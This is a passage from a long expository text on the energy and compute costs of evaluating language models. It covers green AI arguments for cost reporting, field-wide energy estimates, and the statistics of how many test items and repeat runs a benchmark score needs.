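The cost of an extra configuration depends on what it changes. GPT-6 Astra costs $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort, about four times as much. But raising a limit on reasoning tokens may change very little. *ReasonLab* (2026) compared prompting methods and reasoning settings on multiple-choice questions. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. Raising the limit from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 added between 0.5 and 2.1 points across four families of models. At the medium setting, the models used an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of what they were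 allowed. For questions like these, an evaluator can probably skip the intermediate limits and test each model once with reasoning and once without. Harder problems may need more reasoning, so this result shouldn't be generalized to them.

Hardware is another setting that evaluators may want to vary. Harada, Alba and Luque (2026), in *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models*, tested six small models on a desktop computer without a GPU. They limited its processor and memory in five ways to imitate devices ranging from a tiny single-board computer to a laptop. They used three benchmarks with 13,515 items in total: HumanEval for programming, GSM8K for school mathematics and MMLU-Pro for general knowledge. Testing every model on every item under every hardware limit would have required about 405,000 answers, which they estimated would take 200 days.

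The slowest combinations of model, benchmark and hardware limit would have taken most of the time. Under the tightest limit, Mistral-7B, the largest model, took an average of 209 seconds to answer an MMLU-Pro question. At that speed, this one combination would take 29 days to get through all 12,032 questions.

Harada and colleagues instead kept all 164 HumanEval items, drew 200 at random from GSM8K and took 20 from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. This reduced the total to 644 items, about 19,000 answers and an estimated 7 days. They measured the processor's power draw at roughly 20 to 50 watts, so the full plan would have used about 100 to 240 kilowatt-hours and the reduced plan about 3 to 8. The energy saved is modest, and the full plan was impractical because it would have taken too long.

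The smaller sample was adequate for measuring time, memory and energy, which was its purpose, but less suited to ranking the models. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral-7B scored 34.6% and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 28.2%, but with 280 questions the difference was not statistically significant.

The hardware limits greatly affected energy use. Mistral-7B used about 4,300 joules per MMLU-Pro question under the tightest limit and 1,300 under the loosest, with the same accuracy. The processor drew less power under the tightest limit but took seven times as long.

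### Evaluation's share of a model's footprint

Few developers measure the energy used in developing a model, of which evaluation is one part. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured it for the OLMo series, predecessors of Olmo 3 with between 20 million and 13 billion active parameters. The final training runs used 913 megawatt-hours. Earlier development, which final-run figures leave out, used another 459 megawatt-hours over 813 runs. These included failed attempts, searches for good training settings, and small-scale experiments to predict how larger models would behave. The study does not report evaluation separately, so it does not show how much of the development energy went to testing.

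In their 2026 study of Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that development took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82.2%. They compare this with "~50%" in the earlier study, but that figure was development as a proportion of final training. Development made up 41% of total GPU-hours and a third of total energy in that study, so the increase is larger than they suggest. They attribute the increase to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own round of experiments. They also cite an estimate by Denain and Wu, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs make up only 10% to 23% of research computing at three major AI companies.

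The Olmo 3 study breaks its figures down by training stage, and again evaluation isn't a separate category. It would be hard to separate evaluation from training exactly. For example, the team had models answer questions so that it could remove from the training data those they already got right too often. This involves the same computation as a benchmark run, but its purpose is training.

A few smaller projects have logged enough to give a rough idea of how much of their compute went to evaluation. For Moshi, periodic evaluation and lighter checks together took 10% of the compute in the training runs analysed. In *LinMix* the share was around 7%. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026), a study of methods for training small language models, recorded about 577 GPU-hours in its main phase. The final evaluation took 77.5 of those hours, or 13%, and the true share was higher because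 other entries in the log combine training with testing. The three projects are very different, but they suggest that evaluation often takes about a tenth of the compute.

The share is probably smaller for the most expensive models. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, evaluation looks like a "rounding error" for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. A $50,000 benchmark run costs 0.1% as much as training a $50 million model. This comparison probably understates the share because it leaves out the thousands of internal tests that a company runs before release. But even a hundred $50,000 runs would cost only a tenth as much as the training.

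According to the same article, evaluation becomes the largest use of computing for small models with many checkpoints. This is consistent with the arithmetic for very short training runs, though none of the three projects above logged evaluation as its largest use of computing overall. For a few scientific benchmarks, evaluation clearly uses more computing than training, because evaluators must train dozens of new models for each test.

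Evaluation can use a lot of electricity even when it is a small share of a large project. The Olmo 3 project used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours, including the electricity used to generate training data. If evaluation took 7% of that, it used about 860 megawatt-hours, around 550 times as much as the whole of *MÖVE*.

Everyday use can consume far more energy than either training or evaluation. In their 2025 study, Morrison and colleagues measured the energy their models used to answer 2,400 ordinary chat prompts. They calculated that OLMo 2 7B would use as much energy as its final training run after answering 1.05 billion such prompts if they arrived once a second, or 20.9 billion if they all arrived at once. The second figure is higher because a GPU uses far less energy per prompt when it processes many together. Benchmark runs can usually process items together, since all of them are available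 from the start.

Based on the second figure, someone would have to run a 10,000-item benchmark about two million times to use as much energy as training the model once. If each answer were 50 times longer, as with a reasoning model that generates 10,000 tokens, matching the training energy would still take about 40,000 runs. A popular product produces this much output much sooner. Morrison and colleagues noted in 2025 that the largest providers were generating up to hundreds of billions of tokens a day. GPT-5.2 generated 130 million tokens for Artificial Analysis's whole suite, about 0.1% of 100 billion.

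### Estimating a total for the whole field

Neither of the studies by Morrison and colleagues gives a total for the energy the whole AI field uses for evaluation, nor do the smaller projects that logged their own evaluation energy. A rough calculation shows which numbers such a total would require. The counts in the second column below are placeholders, chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Source of evaluation | Assumed number per year | Energy for each | Total |
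|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers that run benchmarks | 10,000 | 100–1,600 kWh | 1–16 GWh |
| Independent tests of new models | 1,000 | 90–3,400 kWh | 0.1–3.4 GWh |
| Development projects the size of Olmo 3 | 50 | 0.12–1.6 GWh | 6–80 GWh |
| All three | | | 7–100 GWh |

The range for papers runs from about the size of ProMoral-Bench to that of *MÖVE*. The experiments for *Reasoning Shift* that ran on local hardware, including failed runs, fall in between: they took at most 1,000 GPU-hours, or about 630 kilowatt-hours on the assumptions used for HELM. The range for independent tests is the one calculated for GPT-5.2's 130 million tokens. For development projects, the calculation assumes that evaluation takes between 1% and 13% of the 12.3 gigawatt-hours that Olmo 3 used. The lower figure is a deliberately cautious guess, and the upper one comes from *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*

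A total of 7 to 100 gigawatt-hours would equal the annual electricity use of roughly 700 to 9,000 US homes. But the table leaves out the companies that build the largest models. A single company that used 100 times as much energy on development as the Olmo 3 project would add 12 to 160 gigawatt-hours, which could more than double the total. The estimate would therefore improve most with data on how much energy these companies use for development and what share of it goes to evaluation. Better counts of papers or leaderboards would make little difference. Companies could calculate the evaluation share from their job logs if they labelled evaluation jobs separately, as the small study of training methods did for its final tests.

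## The green AI argument for reporting cost

Since 2019, a group of researchers has argued that anyone who publishes a research result should also report what it cost to produce. They developed this position, known as green AI, with training in mind, so it needs some adjustment to apply to evaluation.

### Where the argument came from

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the footprint of several well-known language models. They trained each model for up to a day, sampled the power draw of the GPUs and processors, and scaled the readings up to the developers' published training times.

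Strubell and colleagues' best-known figure is 284 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many model designs. That is about five times what a car emits over its lifetime, fuel included. The search improved English–German translation by 0.1 points on a standard quality score. The emissions figure is unreliable because the published training times were for Google's TPU chips, whose power draw wasn't public, so they calculated emissions as if the whole search had run on GPUs. They estimated that the search would have cost $44,000 to $147,000 on TPUs and $0.9 million to $3.2 million on GPUs.

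A second case study is more reliable because it uses the logs of one of the team's own projects. Training the language-analysis model once emitted about 18 kilograms of CO2 equivalent. Developing it took 4,789 jobs over 172 days, used 27 years of GPU time in total, and emitted about 36 tonnes. Reporting only the final run would have left out almost all of the project's emissions.

Strubell and colleagues therefore recommended that authors report training time and how sensitive a model is to its settings, that academics have fair access to computing, and that researchers prioritize efficient hardware and algorithms.

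### Red AI and its formula

A month later, *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms Red AI and Green AI. Red AI is research that gets better results through massive computation, in effect buying them. Green AI is research that produces new results without using more computation, and ideally while using less. A 2025 systematic review with the same short title found that researchers still widely treat this as the standard definition of Green AI.

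Schwartz and colleagues summarise the cost of a result in one line:

**Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H**

The cost of producing a result, R, grows in proportion to E, the cost of processing one example; D, the size of the training dataset; and H, the number of experiments, meaning how many times the developers trained the model while adjusting its settings. Performance grows much more slowly than cost. The image-recognition model ResNeXt used almost 35% more computation than ResNet and was half a percentage point more accurate.

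The formula carries over to evaluation with three substitutions:

- E becomes the cost of one item, which is tokens per item times energy per token.
- D becomes the number of items.
- H becomes the number of runs: models or checkpoints, times configurations, times repeats.

This is the cost identity without the data centre's overhead. Morrison and colleagues note that researchers usually report E × D for training and leave out H. An evaluation paper can also leave out H by reporting only the cost of one clean run and not the pilots, retries and abandoned prompts.

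More training data and more experiments tend to produce a better model, whereas more test items and repeat runs only make its measured score more precise. In evaluation, only increasing E can directly raise the score, by letting the model reason for longer or try again. So "Red AI" in Schwartz and colleagues' sense describes a model that tops a leaderboard by using 50 times as many tokens, but not an evaluator who runs a test ten times to get a reliable average.

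A large H can also make a score misleading. If an evaluator tries 30 configurations and publishes the best score, some of the gain is probably luck, and the score isn't comparable to a rival's score from a single configuration. Readers therefore need to know H to interpret the score, even if they aren't concerned about energy use.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the case for reporting has three premises and a conclusion:

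1. Computation has an environmental cost, and it shuts out researchers who can't afford it.
2. Nobody can compare or deliberately reduce costs that go unreported.
3. Publication rewards accuracy, so researchers have little reason to economise.
4. Cost should therefore be part of the published result, next to the score.

The evidence for the third premise is a small survey. Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading AI conferences and noted what each presented as its main contribution. Accuracy was a target in 90% of the papers from ACL, 80% from NeurIPS and 75% from CVPR. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers offered a new efficiency result, but 55% of the NeurIPS papers addressed efficiency, often through mathematical results on how quickly an algorithm converges.

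The survey didn't look at benchmark papers separately, and the incentives behind them may differ. A new benchmark probably attracts attention by being broad or difficult, and both tend to increase the compute needed to run it. This is a guess, but if it is right, it strengthens the third premise.

In *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020) found evidence that papers rarely reported energy use or carbon emissions. In a random sample of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019, 45 gave some measure of running time, 46 named the hardware, one measured energy, and none gave carbon emissions.

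They offer three reasons to report energy use systematically. Researchers who see their footprint may try to shrink it. If they publish their energy use, they can get credit for reducing it. Once many papers report, others can weigh footprints against benefits or add up the footprint of a whole field, which nobody can yet do properly for evaluation.

Neither team wants to ban compute-intensive research. Schwartz and colleagues call green AI "a valuable *option* not an exclusive mandate". Henderson and colleagues want impact statements used only to raise awareness, partly because some researchers have no access to clean electricity or efficient hardware.

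### What to report

Supporters of reporting disagree about the unit. Each candidate has a weakness:

| Measure | What the evaluator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The benchmark | Items differ greatly in length |
| Tokens | Logs or API responses | Energy per token differs between models |
| FLOPs | The model's architecture | Track energy poorly across architectures |
| GPU-hours | Job logs | Ignore the type of chip and how hard it works |
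| Money | The bill | Reflects prices and margins |
| Energy | Hardware readings or an estimate | Depends on hardware and batch size |
| Carbon | Energy and grid data | Depends on place and time |

Schwartz and colleagues chose to count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. FLOPs don't depend on the hardware, so two laboratories should get the same count for the same model. Henderson and colleagues then tested how well FLOPs predict energy use by running image classifiers 50,000 times each on a single image. FLOPs explained only about 8% of the variation in energy use across different architectures, but 99.9% within one family of models, VGG.

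Language models give another reason to doubt that FLOPs track energy use. Reading a prompt token takes roughly as many operations as writing an answer token, but Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the energy goes to writing the answer when the prompt is short. Anyone testing a closed model whose size is secret also cannot calculate its FLOPs.

The number of items is the easiest figure to report, but it can be badly misleading as a measure of cost. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) compared the number of evaluation samples in each benchmark with the number of tokens processed, across three suites from the HELM project. The rank correlation was 0.83 for HELM MMLU, 0.33 for HELM Classic and 0.14 for HELM Lite, where 1 means the two measures rank the benchmarks identically.

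Token counts are a better measure, and most APIs return them. But they aren't quite comparable across companies, whose software splits text differently, and they don't predict the bill. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 received the same number of input tokens, and Opus produced 3% more output tokens, but testing Opus cost $56.62 and testing Haiku cost $11.02.

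An environmental argument is about energy, so energy seems the natural choice to report where an evaluator can measure it. Carbon adds less than one might expect. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), an energy study of AI agents for software developers, recorded carbon emissions but left them out of the results because all the experiments ran in one place, which made emissions equal to energy multiplied by a constant. Henderson and colleagues likewise ranked algorithms by energy on their leaderboard, because carbon emissions also depend on location and time of day.

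Some researchers fold cost and score into a single number. *Token Arena* (2026) defines joules per correct answer as

**J = (joules per token × tokens per answer) ÷ accuracy**

Suppose two models both use 2 joules per token. One writes 500 tokens per answer and is right half the time, which works out to 2,000 joules per correct answer. The other writes 1,200 tokens and is right 90% of the time, which works out to about 2,670. The first model uses less energy per correct answer, even though it gets half the questions wrong. Ranking it higher makes sense if a user can recognise a wrong answer and try again with the same chance of success, but makes little sense if the model fails on the same questions every time.

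Most evaluations should probably report at least the number of items and runs, the input and output tokens, the model version, and the hardware or provider. Others can later convert this raw data into energy or carbon estimates, and redo the conversion when better figures appear. Henderson and colleagues designed their tracking software to log raw data for the same reason.

### Scores plotted against cost

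A single score, even when reported with the computing used, shows how a model performs at only one computing budget. Many current models score higher when allowed more computing, so the result depends on the budget the evaluator happened to choose. Schwartz and colleagues already recommended publishing a curve of accuracy against budget, because which of two models is better can depend on the computing available.

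A July 2026 note by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, sets out the options for agents. It treats an agent's score as a function of expenditure, s(x), where x can be money, tokens or time. The evaluator can then report:

- the score at a fixed expenditure, s(x), which is how most evaluations work now;
- the expenditure needed to reach a fixed score, s⁻¹(s̄), where s̄ is the target;
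- the score at the plateau, where more spending hardly helps;
- the returns to expenditure, or how steeply the score is still rising.

If a model's score barely changes as the budget grows, its score at one reasonable budget is enough. Otherwise, a single score can mislead. Suppose model A scores 50% at $1 per task and 55% at $10, while model B scores 40% and 70%. A ranks higher at $1 and B at $10, so an evaluator who publishes scores at only one budget determines the ranking by choosing that budget. The cost of reaching a fixed score is also an incomplete measure, because it has no finite value for a model that never reaches that score.

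On a chart of score against cost, a model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model scores at least as high for less, or higher for the same cost. Every other model is dominated, and a user who cares only about score and cost has no reason to choose it.

Which models lie on the efficiency frontier depends on whether score is plotted against price or energy. In the Vals results, Kimi K3 scored highest, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was much cheaper but had a similar estimated footprint. Kimi K3 therefore nearly dominates V4 Pro when score is plotted against energy, but not when it is plotted against price.

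The definitions in METR's note work just as well with x in kilowatt-hours, although the note doesn't discuss energy. In practice, few evaluators can measure energy across a whole curve.

Curves also require more testing, which works against the aim of saving energy. Doubling the budget at each step limits the extra computation. Running every item at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units uses at most 31 units, just under twice the largest run alone. For GPT-6 Astra, adding a low-effort run to a maximum-effort run raises the cost by only a quarter.

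An evaluator can avoid separate runs for each budget by scoring one long run at several points. METR warns that this matches separate runs only if the agent's early steps don't depend on the total budget. An agent told it has a week may well start differently from one told it has a day.

### Who can afford to test

The part of the first premise about access doesn't depend on climate. Strubell and colleagues feared that expensive research would keep people with good ideas from trying them and would direct more funding to groups that were already rich. They proposed shared, publicly funded computing centres. Buying the hardware for their own project would have cost about $145,000 plus electricity, roughly half the estimated price of renting it.

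Testing now raises the same problem. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a test of GPT-4 on long documents that cost $5,000, and argues that such costs make benchmarking unaffordable for independent and academic researchers and have shifted the work to private firms. In its own data, however, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, stayed roughly constant, although some models now cost thousands of dollars to test.

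Larger security tests use so much computing that they are becoming prohibitively expensive to build, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Some safety testers said their time to study a model before release had fallen from weeks to days. They often share one API connection with other testers and soon hit its usage cap.

Smaller tests would help with the bills and the caps, since a tester who needs a tenth of the calls can run more kinds of test before the deadline. But they wouldn't solve every problem the article describes. One evaluation company said that a harder security benchmark would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said deadlines are short, access is limited and benchmarks are expensive because companies let testers in voluntarily.

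Reporting a benchmark's cost helps research groups plan, but it doesn't make the benchmark more affordable. A university group that knows a benchmark takes 50 million tokens per model can work out whether it can afford the test before starting.

### Is evaluation too small to matter?

Evaluation seems to take only about a tenth of a project's computing, so anyone whose sole aim is to cut AI's emissions should start with everyday use and training.

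This objection is a sound point about priorities but a weaker reason not to report. The share is uncertain because so few developers publish it, and it may be growing as models write longer answers. Even a small share of a company's budget can be more than an outside tester can pay.

### Do location and hardware matter more?

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) estimates that four best practices can cut training energy by up to 100 times and emissions by up to 1,000 times. Henderson and colleagues found that moving a job from Estonia, which relied on oil shale, to hydroelectric Quebec cut emissions by a factor of 30, which is more than most methods for shrinking a benchmark can achieve.

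The objection is often right about carbon, but the savings from a cleaner grid and from a shorter test multiply. A test with half the tokens uses about half the energy in either place and leaves more of the clean electricity for others. Evaluators who use an API usually can't choose the data centre or the chips, so the number of tokens may be the only factor they control. Moving a test to Quebec also doesn't make it cheaper for a university to run.

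Patterson and colleagues recommend that papers state their emissions, so that researchers compete on more than model quality. Their figures and Henderson's cover training and model use in general, not evaluation specifically. To compare evaluation costs, researchers would need to run the same benchmark in several places and at several sizes, and publish energy and carbon separately.

### Burden and trade secrets

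Henderson and colleagues suspected that papers omitted energy data partly because it was tedious to collect. Their software, experiment-impact-tracker, needs three lines of code. It doesn't work on every machine, because some don't expose power readings and others show them only to administrators.

For API models, the evaluation software usually has the token counts already, but someone has to save them. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark for judging scientific ideas, reports total spending of $11,364.33. It splits that spending into input and output for OpenAI's models, but gives only totals for Gemini and Claude where the logs lacked the detail. Reporting takes little work if evaluators plan ahead, and much more if they have to reconstruct the figures afterwards.

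Secrecy is a harder problem, because publishing the energy and tokens used in each run might help a company's rivals guess the size of its model or the efficiency of its servers. *The Price of Progress* also criticizes private evaluation firms, including Artificial Analysis, for withholding some of their cost data. Artificial Analysis now publishes averages per task, which suggests that a firm can disclose at least this much and stay in business. Model developers could publish annual totals for evaluation, which would reveal little about any single model.

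### Would people spend the savings on more tests?

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. The rebound effect is economists' term for the extra use that follows an efficiency gain. When the extra use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises, which is called Jevons' paradox.

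Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that rebound effects apply to AI. They distinguish direct rebound, where people use more of the product that became cheaper, from indirect rebound, where they spend the savings on something else. Their evidence for direct rebound is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though each generation of chips is more efficient. This is consistent with direct rebound but doesn't prove it, because better models and increased investment would also have raised demand.

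Patterson and colleagues were more optimistic, reporting that machine learning had stayed below 15% of Google's energy use for three years. But machine learning's energy use still grows if its share holds steady while the total rises. Luccioni and colleagues point out that Google's emissions rose by 48% from 2019 to its 2024 report, mainly because of data centres. They also acknowledge that predictions in the early 2000s that computing would overwhelm the electricity supply were wrong, partly because forecasters underestimated gains in efficiency.

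*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names two conditions for direct rebound: an efficiency gain and elastic demand, meaning that people buy noticeably more when the price falls. A simple model shows how much the second one matters. Suppose a shorter benchmark makes each run ten times cheaper in both money and energy, and the number of runs rises by 10 to the power of the elasticity:

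| Elasticity | Number of runs | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 10% of before |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% of before |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times as many | 158% of before |

Elasticity probably varies between evaluators. A company that tests a finished model once for its announcement has little reason to test it ten times just because each test takes less computing. A team training a model might test every checkpoint instead of every tenth. An academic group that always spends its fixed computing budget has an elasticity of exactly 1. If each test took a tenth of the computing, the group would get ten times as many results and save no electricity.

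That group still clearly gains from tests that use less energy, because it learns more from the same total, but it shouldn't describe the gain as an environmental saving. No published study appears to measure rebound in evaluation. A team could measure it by counting its runs and total energy use before and after adopting a smaller benchmark. The energy used per run would not show the effect, which is a good reason to report totals as well.

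### Who asks for evaluation costs today

Two sets of guidelines cover evaluation directly. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) wrote a checklist for people who build benchmarks. Builders should report the computing that the benchmark requires, offer a version that needs less computing alongside the full one, and say where the results are unreliable. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for documenting evaluations, evaluators would report the resources needed, how they measured costs and what the figures leave out. They would also explain any difference between the planned and the actual resources, which would reveal failed runs. The format's examples of cost metrics include tokens, dollars and time, but not energy.

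Conference rules are less specific. In their checklists, NeurIPS asks authors for the hardware type, memory and running time for each experiment, and ACL asks for the total computing budget. Both checklists apply to evaluation experiments, but neither requires energy figures or a separate total for testing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested making energy reporting a condition of submission and awarding green badges. Henderson and colleagues also proposed badges, citing a psychology journal where the share of articles reporting open data rose from 3% to 39% within a year of the journal introducing badges.

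AI Energy Score, a project that Hugging Face launched with partners in 2025, rates models by the GPU energy they use on a standard set of tasks. The ratings help people choose an efficient model, but they don't include the energy used to test how capable that model is.

An annex to the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers who don't know the figure may estimate it from the computing used. The annex also requires developers of the most powerful models to describe their evaluation methods and results, but not the energy those evaluations used. The documentation goes to regulators on request, so the public may never see it. Morrison and colleagues refer to a separate part of the Act, which encourages voluntary standards for reporting environmental impact.

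Voluntary reporting has a poor record so far. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, 2023) found that the share of Hugging Face models with reported carbon emissions had stalled. At a summit in Paris, a group of countries and 37 AI companies formed a coalition to develop standards for energy reporting, but Tech Policy Press's *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* argues that voluntary commitments won't be enough.

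A few evaluators already publish costs alongside scores. Lemonnier, Kluska and Morel, in *Sustainable LLM Benchmarking*, tested two small OpenAI models on six benchmarks and reported the score, price, running time and estimated carbon for each. The tests cost about $28 and emitted about 3 kilograms of carbon. They calculated carbon by multiplying output tokens by a fixed factor for each model, so the carbon figures add little to the token counts. The breakdown by benchmark is more useful because it shows where shrinking the test could cut emissions most. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had 40% of the questions and produced 74% of the emissions, while Winogrande had 33% of the questions and produced 13%.

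## How many test items and repeat runs a result needs

Using fewer test items or repeat runs saves energy but makes the score less certain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate that uncertainty for language model evaluations.

### Why a score is an estimate

If a model solves 50 of 100 programming problems, readers of that score usually want to know how well the model programs in general, rather than how it did on those particular problems. Another 100 problems of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. Miller therefore treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a huge, unseen population of possible items, and the score as an estimate of the model's average over that population.

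For items marked right or wrong, the standard error (typical chance error) of that estimate follows in four steps:

1. Let p be the model's true success rate. Each item scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so item scores have a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of p(1−p).
2. The variances of independent items add up, so the total over n items has a variance of n × p(1−p).
3. The score is the total divided by n. This divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1−p)/n.
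4. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

**Standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)**

For the model that solved half of 100 problems, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score, here from 40% to 60%, contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

The error shrinks with the square root of n, the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items and about four times the energy. The energy figures below use the hypothetical benchmark from the cost identity, where 1,000 answers of 500 tokens used 0.33 kilowatt-hours.

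| Items | Standard error at a 50% score | Energy, 500-token answers | Energy, 10,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.03 kWh | 0.7 kWh |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 0.13 kWh | 2.7 kWh |
| 1,600 | 1.25 points | 0.53 kWh | 11 kWh |
| 6,400 | 0.6 points | 2.1 kWh | 43 kWh |

Cutting items reduces precision least in large benchmarks. Going from 6,400 items to 1,600 saves 16 times as much energy as going from 400 to 100, and it adds 0.6 points to the standard error, compared with 2.5 for the smaller benchmark.

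If the aim is only to predict the score on a full benchmark of N items, a random subset of n items gives a slightly more precise estimate than the formula suggests. The standard error is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), which reduces it by about 5% when the subset has a tenth of the items.

The formula also assumes that items are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, which means DROP's questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 2,500 items, made up of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, and they gave about as much precision as 700 independent items. Evaluators who want to shrink such a benchmark should usually keep all the passages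 or problems and ask fewer questions about each.

### Comparing two models

If two models answer different test items, chance errors in both scores affect the comparison. The standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. If each model scores about 50% on 200 items, the standard error is 5 percentage points for the difference and 3.5 for each score.

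When two models are tested on the same items, some of the error in comparing them cancels out, because an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores. In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each item and calculates the standard error of those differences. Pairing reduces the error more when the models tend to fail the same items.

Sida Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. In many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference, which compares two models item by item, was about the same as that of one model's score. As a rule of thumb, then, a paired comparison needs only half as many items per model as testing each model on a separate set. On HumanEval's 164 items, models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance without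 pairing, and by 8 points with it.

Pairing uses no extra energy, but it requires item-by-item results. If a developer publishes only an overall score, anyone who wants a paired comparison has to run that model again.

### Two sources of variation

Because a model's answers also vary from run to run, a score has two sources of variation:

- A is the variation between items, or how much the model's chance of success differs from one item to another.
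- B is the variation between repeat answers to one item, averaged over all items.

If the model always gets some items right and always gets the others wrong, B is zero. If it has the same chance on every item, A is zero. Repeat runs average out B but leave A unchanged, so with n items and K runs:

**Variance = (A + B/K)/n**

Energy use grows with n × K. For items marked right or wrong, A + B = p(1−p), so the formula for a single run is the same as the earlier one.

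A model with A = 0.15 and B = 0.10 scores 50%. For this model, the table shows the standard error for the general skill and for the chosen items alone.

| Design | Answers generated | Error for the general skill | Error for these items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one run | 200 | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 items, two runs | 200 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 30 items, 64 runs | 1,920 | 7.1 points | 0.7 points |

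Measuring general skill by running 30 items 64 times each uses almost ten times as much energy as running 200 items once each, and has twice the error. For a fixed total of T answers, the variance is (A × K + B)/T, which rises with K, the number of runs per item. An evaluator with enough suitable items should therefore run each one once.

The last column applies when the evaluator cares only about these 30 items, as with a fixed list of tasks a product must handle. The choice of items then adds no error, so A drops out and the variance is B/(n × K).

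Treating 30 items run 64 times as 1,920 independent items is a mistake. It gives a standard error of 1.1 points, which is far too small for estimating the general skill and too large for estimating performance on those 30 items. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of this mistake on 99 recent programming problems, which they ran five times on each of 16 models. The usual pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same 99. With correct intervals, they couldn't distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard.

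### Thirty competition problems

The 30-item design resembles common practice. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and DeepSeek averages its models' scores over 64 runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined how stable such scores are. One extra correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points on AIME and by 2.5 points on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems.

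Hochlehnert and colleagues ran a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters ten times on AIME 2024. Its average score was 28.7%, and individual runs typically differed from that average by 4.8 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the typical difference was only 0.3 points, though this came from just three runs. They recommend at least ten runs for benchmarks as small as AIME.

The reported figures imply that A, the variance between problems, is about 0.14 and B, the variance between runs on the same problem, is about 0.07. The average score over ten runs then has a standard error of about 1.5 points for those 30 problems, but nearly 7 points for competition mathematics in general. More runs would barely reduce the 7-point error. The same model scored 22.3% on AIME 2025, a drop that the choice of problems alone could explain.

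Too few runs can also make a new training method look better than it is. Open-RS is a set of three models trained further from this DeepSeek model, and its developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, the three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR, based on the same DeepSeek model, averaged 37.0% and did improve significantly across benchmarks.

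Repeat runs on one machine can't average out differences between machines. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on five computing clusters, AIME scores varied by up to 8%, even after averaging over several runs.

### When repeat runs are worth the energy

Repetition can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + B/A, even with infinitely many runs. Zhou and colleagues found a median factor of 1.34 for their models, so repetition could narrow the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%. For the model that benefited most, the limit was 23%, about the same as in the worked example. On average, the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little variation between runs for repetition to average out.

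These values come from one benchmark and one temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature, 0.3, and B would probably be larger at higher ones.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as testing new items first and then, when the items ran out, varying the wording of the prompt.

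Repeat runs make more sense in three situations.

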